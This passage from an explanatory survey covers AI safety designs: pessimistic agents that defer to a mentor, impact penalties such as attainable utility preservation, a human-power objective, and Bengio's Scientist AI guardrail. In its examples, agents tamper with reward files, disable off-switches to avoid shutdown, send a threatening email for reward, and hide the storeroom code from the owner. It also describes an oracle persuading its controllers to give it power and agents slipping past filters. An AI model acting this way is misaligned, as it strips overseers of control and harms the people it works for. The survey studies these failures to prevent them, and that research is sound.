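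The designers don't need to know which events to fear, because every sufficiently simple event has its own doomsday model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues used a similar "normal until E" hypothesis to show how an agent could exploit an uncertain imitator, but in the pessimistic agent this kind of hypothesis helps the designers.

Pessimism might also discourage the agent from tampering with its reward file. If the agent takes seriously both the hypothesis that its reward depends on the file and the hypothesis that its reward depends on the bakery, it judges tampering by the less favorable hypothesis, under which the owner is unhappy and the reward is low. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and recommend demanding more rigor because its conclusion is reassuring.

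### How much caution the guarantee needs

The safety bound requires a pessimism level far above 95%. The product c_E · w(μ) is the doomsday model's starting weight, so at β = 0.99 the bound applies only if that weight is above 1%.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true model gains weight. But this doesn't change c_E, because the doomsday model predicts that period equally well. Suppose the agent weights models by their length, as AIXI does, and E takes 30 extra bits to describe. Then c_E is about one in a billion. Even if the true model has a weight of 1/2, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be below about five in a trillion. The agent may well behave safely at lower values of β, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

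This weakens Cohen and Hutter's case that the agent would be useful. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to modestly outperform people, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain. But at five in a trillion, the agent can be relied on to use only patterns it is almost completely sure of. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

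The owner's help keeps the agent from being paralyzed. On the first night after a change of currency, every order is unprecedented, so the agent may assign every plan a worst-case value of 0. The owner then places one order, and the agent receives a positive reward, which refutes the doomsday model for the new currency. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, Y = 0 only a finite number of times.

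### When the mentor makes mistakes

The safety guarantee covers only what the agent does, so it still holds if the owner herself pays a fraudulent supplier. If she pays one in advance and is lucky, that sets a precedent, and the guarantee no longer rules out the agent doing the same every night. She will also tend to be in charge in new situations, where her own experience helps least.

The agent may even lead the mentor to cause an event that the agent itself avoids causing. In the coin example, let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. A mentor flipping alone would probably never cause E, but Cohen and Hutter show that E is certain to happen once the agent is choosing. The safety theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause E itself, so the mentor will usually cause it with an ordinary flip. Similarly, the agent's habit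 of ordering from the cheapest supplier might leave the others nearly bankrupt, and one ordinary order by the owner could then bankrupt them.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a Hippocratic principle that allows for a fallible human. It requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation and judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. An earlier design of hers instead assumed that the human avoids every trap, or irreversible disaster, and sometimes acts optimally.

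Steven Byrnes explains how this could work in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. The user keeps reporting her estimated chances of success and failure over the next hour, day and month if she carries on alone. Suppose she correctly puts her chance of failing in the next hour at 1%. The AI samples five courses of action from its model of what she would do, then takes the one it expects to leave her most hopeful. The chance of failure is now at most 5%, by the same reasoning as for a quantilizer. The AI takes over for the hour only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

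If the user plays Russian roulette once and survives, this AI still may not play it on her behalf all day. But the principle protects her only as well as she judges danger. If she mistakes a dangerous plan for a safe one, the AI can follow it and still satisfy the principle.

### The missing hypothesis and the impossible computation

None of these proofs holds if the true model of the world is missing from the agent's list of hypotheses. If no model on the list allows for a supplier who commits fraud, for example, the agent could be 99.99% pessimistic and still send the money. Cohen and Hutter call the assumption that the list includes the true model innocuous if the list is as large as AIXI's. But the safety theorem needs a list of models that run within limits on time and memory, so they have to assume that the real world fits within those limits.

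Byrnes argues in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that no agent's list could contain the true model of our world, because the world includes the computer the agent runs on. Kosoy and Alex Appel's answer, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that leave some questions unanswered. For example, a hypothesis about a string of bits might specify that every odd-numbered bit is zero and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis can be true even if nobody could write down the whole truth.

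The pessimistic agent is also hard to compute. No computer could run it with AIXI's list of every program. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm for simpler lists, but it goes through every possible future up to a planning horizon. For a bakery with ten possible orders, ten possible observations and two levels of reward, the algorithm would have to plan 44 steps ahead at a discount rate of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, which means going through about 10^101 futures.

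Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the safety properties. Byrnes is doubtful about Bayesian designs in general. He suspects that an algorithm that only updates weights can't reach human ability, and that a more capable algorithm would have to plan how to improve its own world model. Such an algorithm might develop unintended goals inside the part that was only supposed to learn.

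### The AIXI Labs program

In 2026 AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit, announced that it would try to extend guarantees like Cohen's to language-model agents. It plans to prove safety results for variants of AIXI, adapt the most promising methods to these agents, and test experimentally whether the methods still work. The lab also hopes to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligent AI would be dangerous. It thinks its safeguards are likely to succeed only if alignment turns out to be easy and there is somewhat more time than many people expect.

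Experimental work has hardly begun. In a job advertisement, AIXI Labs says the scientist it hires will build the experimental work "essentially from scratch". It lists a core team of three: Marcus Hutter, Aram Ebtekar and the founder, Cole Wyeth.

The main difficulty is that a language model doesn't come with a list of world models whose weights its designers can read. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests approximating pessimism by detecting inputs unlike the training data, perhaps with a mixture of experts, a model that combines several specialized networks. The agent could then defer to its mentor on unfamiliar inputs. But the detector is also a trained system, and the designers would depend on it most for inputs unlike its own training data.

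The team's published work so far is theoretical. The closest thing to a successor to the 2020 agent is in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026). This agent maximizes ordinary expected value instead of searching for the worst case. It is cautious because it is designed to believe that rewards can fall as low as −L, a large negative number, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects to have much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new.

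A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. In the flour example, paying the supplier now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1·L. If L is at least 19 and the agent has no better plan, it defers. The mentor also takes over occasionally at random, so the agent can learn from the mentor without exploring by itself.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has. Unlike the 2020 bound, their safety bound doesn't get worse as the true environment gets more complex. They also allow several mentors, and prove that in the long run the agent does noticeably worse than the best of them on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

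The agent could still take a very long time to catch up. With L = 19, the bound behind this result is no better than a trivial one until the agent has taken at least 14 billion steps. In the proof's schedule, a random handover begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount rate of γ = 0.9 and one order a night, mentors would still be placing about half the orders after ten years. A less demanding schedule might work in practice, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

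Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, address the more basic question of how to interpret hypotheses that predict only the beginning of a history. Researchers sometimes treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat it as total ignorance, and work out how an agent could calculate expected value under that interpretation. Ebtekar and Cohen mention that an agent could also be made pessimistic by assuming a reward of −L wherever a hypothesis makes no prediction.

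### Does real training lead to AIXI?

AIXI Labs' approach depends on real systems resembling its mathematical ones. The lab believes that agents which keep learning from reward over long periods will converge toward some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It concedes that this claim needs more rigor, and that it doesn't know how closely systems will resemble AIXI or how they will come to do so.

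A commenter on the announcement accepts that one could define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to think that systems trained by today's methods form such a series. AIXI maximizes reward whether or not the reward reflects what anyone wants. Developers use reward to convey what they want, and they have settled on methods that do this fairly well. They first train a model on human text, then reward it in short episodes that people can judge. The commenter expects developers to replace these methods only with others that also convey their wishes, and so thinks researchers should study agents that get better and better at working out what a person wants, and ask whether and when such an agent would stop paying attention to what that person wants.

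In reply to other comments, the lab's side described language models as the best known approximation to AIXI. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give part of the argument for this. No learner can do better than chance on every possible problem, so any successful learner must favor some patterns from the start, and past experience can't justify that preference without assuming another preference. They propose favoring patterns that a short program can produce from the information already at hand. A rival can predict better than an ideal learner of this kind only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the answer. They also cite evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this ideal.

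Even if they are right, this supports only the part of the comparison about how AIXI predicts. AIXI also maximizes reward, and the commenter objects to that.

The objection is strong for chatbots trained in short episodes. It is weaker for the long-running agents the lab has in mind, because people would find it much harder to judge what they were rewarding. Nobody has yet shown how such agents would behave.

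A rule for deferring in unfamiliar situations could be useful whichever side is right. But the proofs require an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case or the best expected value, and a trained network may do neither. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* aims to transfer only guarantees that survive moderate errors in the constants. The 2020 safety bound is a poor candidate because 1 − β must be about a thousand times smaller for an event that takes ten more bits to describe.

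## Agents penalized for side effects

A pessimistic agent avoids actions whose results it can't be sure of. Designers could instead penalize an agent for changing things that have nothing to do with its task.

Researchers first hoped for a measure of impact that doesn't depend on what people value. Designers would subtract a penalty for impact from the task reward, and the agent would do its task while changing little else. Even if its goal were wrong, it would do little damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that this should help because the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

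### Why counting changes fails

The simplest measure counts how many features of the world differ from how they were at the start. Suppose a robot has to push a crate out of its way. It can push the crate one square to the right, where the robot can still move it later, or one square down into a corner, where the crate will be stuck for good. The crate moves one square either way, so both pushes get the same penalty.

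Penalizing an agent for any difference between the world and its starting state also penalizes changes that the agent didn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer.

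If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can still restore the original state, any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state. Wedging the crate in the corner gets a high penalty because it rules out every state in which the crate is anywhere else.

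### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalizes this idea from states to goals with a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and unrelated to its task. The attainable utility of a goal is the most reward the agent could expect if it pursued only that goal from now on. (Turner's later theorems about power average the same kind of quantity.) The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals, but it receives a penalty when an action changes how well it *could* pursue them, compared with doing nothing.

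The method relies on different goals needing many of the same things. A broken oven would hinder many possible goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. If they later correct the reward, the agent will still have a working oven.

Let Q_i(s, a) be the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and pursues goal i afterwards, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

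penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a)/scale(s),

where the sums run over the auxiliary goals, R is the task reward, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the bakery's agent earns a task reward of 0.5 for an ordinary flour order and 0.8 for a threatening email that halves the price. After a threat, the supplier will refuse most future orders. The table gives the attainable utility of three auxiliary goals, none of which mentions the supplier.

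| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Order flour | Send the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock as much rye flour as possible | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Stock as much butter as possible | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Hold as much cash as possible | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 17 |

The scale is 30. With λ = 0.9, the order is worth 0.5 − 0.9 · 1/30 = 0.47 and the threat is worth 0.8 − 0.9 · 17/30 = 0.29, so the agent places the order. With λ = 0.3, the order is worth 0.49 and the threat is worth 0.63, so the agent sends the threat.

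The penalty counts the extra cash as well as the losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because, when the owner is about to switch the agent off, avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can achieve. If the penalty counted only decreases, the agent could hide from her without being penalized.

### The choice of baseline

The penalty also depends on which state of the world designers compare the outcome with. Instead of the starting state, they can use the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway, but it creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose an agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and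 puts the vase back on the belt.

AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Each contained one side effect that the task reward ignored. The main AUP agent had a perfect model of its world, planned nine steps ahead and used 30 random auxiliary goals.

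| Agent | Crate stuck in corner | Collision with a person | Off-switch disabled | Vase put back on belt | Pallet stopped on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
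| AUP, compared with never having acted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, counting only decreases | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP without a world model | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The version of relative reachability tested here counted only decreases in reachability and compared the world with one where the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's step-by-step baseline and penalized absolute changes, so the results support those two choices more than the use of auxiliary goals. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the step-by-step baseline but penalizes only negative changes, the choice that failed the off-switch test.

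In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This is some evidence that different goals require the same things, at least in a world with a few dozen states.

### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

Doing nothing is not always safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway. If the agent does nothing, the car probably crashes. Steering to avoid the crash is therefore a large departure from the baseline of doing nothing, and the agent is penalized for it.

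The comparison can also miss harm, such as the bankruptcy of suppliers that the bakery's agent never uses. These suppliers would also get no order if the agent did nothing that night, so the penalty doesn't include their losses.

In chaotic settings, almost any action eventually changes many details, such as the weather. Lindner and colleagues point out that a strong penalty for these changes stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may let real damage through along with the harmless changes. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting these details. Describing the world more coarsely may help, but small disturbances can still change which days it rains.

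Comparing one step at a time also removes the incentive for useful offsetting. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't cancel the penalty. Lindner and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to allow this kind of offsetting while still preventing the agent from undoing its own task. One proposal is to compare the world with one where the agent never acted, but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. They object that such an agent has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it would lose the continuing reward.

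### Harm that takes several steps

An agent doesn't necessarily escape the penalty by splitting harm into small steps. If it destroys an ability in ten equal steps, it is penalized for each one. But it can escape most of the penalty if an early step determines what will happen later while barely changing what the agent *could* still do.

Turner and colleagues show this with the off-switch. The agent has two steps in which to disable it, and the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step that the agent stays on. At a discount rate of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. The agent can get all 250 by disabling the switch immediately, or 249 by waiting one step and disabling it then. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore 1, even though doing so prevents shutdown and secures the 250 points. The AUP agent without a world model failed the off-switch test for this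 reason.

An agent with a world model can look further ahead by comparing what would happen if it disabled the switch and then did nothing for several steps with what would happen if it did nothing throughout. It ends up running in the first case and off in the second, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues make this comparison at a single later time, so their penalty can miss effects that arrive after it. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. With either method, the agent can avoid only the delayed harm that its model predicts.

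### SafeLife

Gridworlds are so small that an agent can learn the value of every action in every state. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. According to the paper, AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020) then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for creating gray cells or removing red ones, and the side effects were disturbances to green cells, which the reward ignored. They used only one auxiliary goal. Its reward was the output of a neural network trained to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The table compares AUP with an agent trained without a penalty.

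| Task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% of the ordinary agent's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create gray cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |

On two of the first three tasks, an agent with a simple penalty for changed cells had fewer side effects than AUP, though it earned less reward. Little changes in those three tasks unless the agent changes it, so counting changed cells is close to measuring side effects directly. On the fourth task, where cells also change by themselves, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

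These are good results for a method that was given no information about green cells. However, Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments they were trained in, and the agents could still do damage while learning. They also used the one-step comparison, which has the off-switch problem. When they raised λ well above 0.5 on one task, the agent stopped moving.

### Shah's three requirements

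The alignment researcher Rohin Shah strongly suspects, but doesn't claim to have proved, that no impact measure can meet three requirements at once: being independent of human values, preventing every catastrophic plan, and leaving the agent able to do useful things. A rule that forbids every action meets the first two but makes the agent useless.

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, host Daniel Filan asked how deliberately sending a hurricane into an important city differs from other effects on the climate, apart from the fact that people care about the city. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, agreed that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values.

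AUP comes closest to meeting the first requirement, because its auxiliary goals can be random. But somebody has to choose λ, and Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something effective. This takes little knowledge of human values, but it doesn't guarantee that the first useful setting is safe.

AUP also doesn't rule out every catastrophic plan. If an action destroys the agent's ability to pursue all its auxiliary goals, the penalty equals the scale, so the agent loses exactly λ. It will still take the action if that earns more than λ in extra task reward. Designers could set λ above the largest possible task reward, but in the gridworlds this stopped the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal there earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing was therefore penalized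 as heavily as destroying everything, which left the agent with a reward of 1 − λ.

Some harms barely affect the penalty because AUP measures only what the *agent* can do. Suppose the bakery's agent changes the code to the storeroom and keeps the new one to itself. It can fetch flour as easily as before, so its attainable utilities hardly change, but the owner can no longer run her bakery.

AUP therefore fits Shah's suspicion. It met all three requirements in the gridworlds at λ = 0.67, but each of those worlds had only one hazard. The suspicion would matter less if a safe measure needed only a little information about human values. Turner and colleagues speculate that auxiliary goals somewhat related to the agent's work would do well in more realistic environments. For a bakery, sensible auxiliary goals would be keeping the floor clean and the suppliers willing to sell, and designers could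 choose these without a complete theory of what people want. But the more an impact limit relies on human norms, the more it resembles a motivation that designers have to instill correctly.

### Impact and human power since 2025

Impact measures have been hard to apply to current AI agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers them limited to simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) avoid this problem by replacing attainable utilities with scores from outside overseers. They penalize an action when its scores differ from those of a cautious default.

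According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have done more to test language-model agents for unrequested changes than to train agents not to make them. The paper trains agents on examples of actions they must not take, but none of its agents learned to ask for clarification when a contact was ambiguous. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether an agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions don't mention.

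Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to protect what people can do instead of what the agent can do. They proposed this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and developed the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their agent doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. For each person and each possible goal g, it estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain the goal, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

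I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4, or 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 · 0.25 = 1, and the person has zero bits. When the agent adds up power across people, it gives extra weight to those who have the least.

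This agent would have a reason to leave the storeroom code alone, since changing it would reduce the owner's power. But its objective doesn't limit its impact. The agent favors actions that increase human power over the long term, which could include sweeping changes such as taking power away from the people who have the most. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would accept correction, but they also expect it to protect itself from harm. Those two behaviors could conflict if the agent judged that people would have less power without it. It also needs an accurate model of how people would behave for each goal they might have.

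The 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham conclude only that the objective might be beneficial, and safer than giving an agent a utility function to maximize directly.

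## The Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Unlike all the agents discussed so far, which choose their own actions in pursuit of some goal, the Scientist AI has no goal and only answers questions. The bakery's owner would ask it what each possible order would probably lead to, then choose one and place it herself.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for such systems in 2012 and called them tools. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car or try to make anyone follow the route. He thought a very capable AI could work the same way. Karnofsky later changed his mind and began to advocate research on AI risk, but people kept returning to the idea.

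The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expects tools to lose out to agents, partly because a tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice. A company that lets its trading program buy and sell by itself will beat one whose traders approve each order. Agents should also be better at thinking, because a system that can decide which data to learn from, which calculation to run next and when to stop will tend to find better answers than one that can't. Each of those decisions is an action, so someone who wants only good answers may still end up with an agent.

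The history of language models supports at least the commercial part of this. Developers first trained them to predict text, and companies now sell agents built from them.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks a system without goals could still be highly capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called the Scientist AI after an idealized scientist who tries to understand the world and leaves changing it to others.

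### The pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues name three "pillars of agency", each of which comes in degrees. Two of them are intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, and affordances, the things a system can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome is conscious but can't move, so they have no affordances, however intelligent they are.

Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities for what a photograph shows is not goal-directed, but it would have a preference if its designers gave cats twice as much weight as dogs in training.

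Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most accidents of that kind. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it is supposed to have no goals, and its only affordance is to report probabilities. The design constrains both goals and affordances in case one of the constraints fails.

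The constraint on affordances limits the system's influence less than it seems to, because people act on what the system tells them. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, describes how a sufficiently skilled oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers, might talk its controllers into giving it more power. One of the paper's remedies is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. A single probability carries about as little information, but a system that answers millions of questions has far more influence than one that answers a single question. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on the system having no goals.

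### How it arrives at a probability

The Scientist AI has two parts. Its world model generates theories about what causes what, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each query pairs a question and its context (X) with a possible answer (Y), and the system returns the probability of Y given X.

A theory's weight falls with its length, as in AIXI, and rises with how well it fits the data. It is proportional to

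2^(−length in bits) · (probability of the data under the theory).

Suppose the bakery's sales fall one week. One theory, that a rival has opened nearby, takes 10 bits to state and gives the fall a probability of 0.2. Another, that the last delivery of flour was stale and customers noticed, takes 12 bits and gives the fall a probability of 0.8. The second theory's two extra bits divide its weight by four, but it gives the fall four times the probability, so the two theories end up with equal weight.

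The owner now asks whether sales will recover next week. The probability is 10% under the rival theory and 70% under the flour theory. If these are the only theories and they are equally likely, the answer is 40%. A model trained by ordinary methods might settle on either theory and output its figure with too much confidence.

No computer could list every theory, so neural networks have to approximate both steps. One network learns to propose theories in proportion to their weight, so it covers the plausible ones instead of only the best. The inference machine then trains on imaginary examples generated from those theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules. In the same way, more computing power should bring the Scientist AI closer to the correct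 probabilities without more real data.

The comparison is optimistic because AlphaGo's designers already knew the rules of Go, whereas the Scientist AI has to learn its rules. An error in those rules would carry over to all the imaginary examples. Bengio and colleagues concede that the first network might never propose some important theory, and that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

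### Explaining people instead of imitating them

Before any further training, a language model predicts what a person would write next. Bengio and colleagues don't count this prediction as goal-directed, but people have goals, and a model that imitates them may act on those goals too. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests this imitation could explain some puzzling misbehavior, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

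A language model trained on a supplier's brochure that claims its flour never spoils learns to produce similar sentences. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record that the supplier's 2025 brochure *stated* that its flour never spoils, which leaves open whether the claim is true. One possible cause of the statement is that the flour really never spoils, and another is that the supplier wants to sell flour. The system must estimate the probability of each.

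*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal requirement. Every record must be either a factual observation (a measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement) or a "communication act" with its source and date. Most text is a communication act. The system therefore treats a sentence in which somebody begs not to die as evidence about that person, and has no reason to adopt the wish.

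The 2026 paper specifies what this conversion must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The paper also has to assume that the system will learn to answer factual questions in fields where nearly all its data are people's statements. If the system misinterpreted such a question as a request for what a respected expert would say, its answers might look right wherever anyone could check them. Bengio and colleagues require the system to state the claims its answer relies on and give each a probability, which makes some such errors easier to find. They acknowledge that beliefs the system can't put into words could still escape notice.

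### Blocking another agent's actions

Companies will probably build agents anyway, so Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. An ordinary agent proposes an action, and the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The guardrail might let the agent proceed, ask a person for approval, or fall back on a safer action.

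The designers don't need one precise definition of harm. If the owner has told the agent not to "mistreat suppliers", the guardrail checks an order against several plausible readings of the phrase and can reject it if it violates any of them.

In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an output with the probability if it releases nothing. This avoids one problem with impact penalties, which can punish an agent for steering a car out of danger. Steering would pass the guardrail, since doing nothing is riskier. But when doing nothing is very dangerous, a reckless action may pass too.

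A guardrail contains the agent behind it, and the agent may look for a way around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. Roughly, a prompt can be encoded so that the stronger system has enough computing power to decode it but the filter does not. Bengio and colleagues already require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Critics ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if a trustworthy system is that capable.

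One answer is that a predictor doesn't carry out tasks, and the owner may want something that does. She could build an agent from the Scientist AI itself, which Bengio and colleagues suggest as a starting point for stronger guarantees. The impossibility result also relies on a model constructed for the proof. The result rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but it is weaker evidence of how often a good filter would fail in practice.

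### A bound on the risk

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to make an estimate that is unlikely to be too low when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. An average across theories can be too low if most theories predict less harm than the true one. Using the highest estimate from any theory is safe, but it may rule out every action. Their solution, as in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, is to use the highest estimate among the plausible theories.

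Suppose the bakery's agent is about to pay a new supplier in advance, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 10% chance of harm.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is reliable | 0.6 | 1% |
| The supplier is careless | 0.3 | 5% |
| The supplier is dishonest | 0.1 | 50% |

The average chance of harm is 7.1%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the payment.

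The 2024 paper gives one rule for observations that are independent draws from the same unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm under that theory, then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the highest product. Here the products are 0.6%, 1.5% and 5%. The theory with the 5% product gives a 50% chance of harm, so the guardrail blocks the payment.

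With enough data, this estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The true theory τ* eventually has the highest weight. The selected theory τ' has at least as high a product, so

weight(τ') · harm(τ') ≥ weight(τ*) · harm(τ*).

Since τ' has no more weight than τ*, the chance of harm under τ' must be at least as high as under τ*. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

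The other rule does not assume independence. The designers choose a number α between 0 and 1, and a theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. The guardrail uses the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory. With α = 0.2, it excludes the theory that the supplier is dishonest, estimates the risk at 5% and allows the payment. With α = 0.05, all three theories are plausible, so it estimates the risk at 50% and blocks the payment.

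Let P(τ*) be the weight the true theory had before any data came in, and let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the plausible theories

at every step and for every action. The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely misleads very badly. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise its weight stays above α, so the true theory always counts as plausible.

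Like the pessimistic agent, this guardrail needs the true theory to be on its list, and the bound requires a very small α if that theory is complicated. If the true theory takes 30 bits to state and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, α must be just under one in 100 billion. With α that small, the guardrail must consider any rival that fits the record equally well and is up to 36 bits longer, even after the true theory has gained nearly all the weight. These rivals could easily include a doomsday model like Cohen and Hutter's.

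Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. They also leave open how to calculate the weights and how to find the most alarming plausible theory quickly enough to be useful. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Someone must also supply data about harm, but doesn't have to write a definition of it.

### The exploding bandit

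The 2024 paper tests these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent. An unknown subset of the features determines each arm's average reward, and the agent learns which features matter by pulling arms. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is close to the best arm's average reward, so that arm is also the most likely to cause an explosion. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games in each setting.

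They compared their guardrails with one that averaged over the theories and one that used the true theory, which a guardrail wouldn't normally know. With α close to 0, the plausible-theories guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes slightly better or worse.

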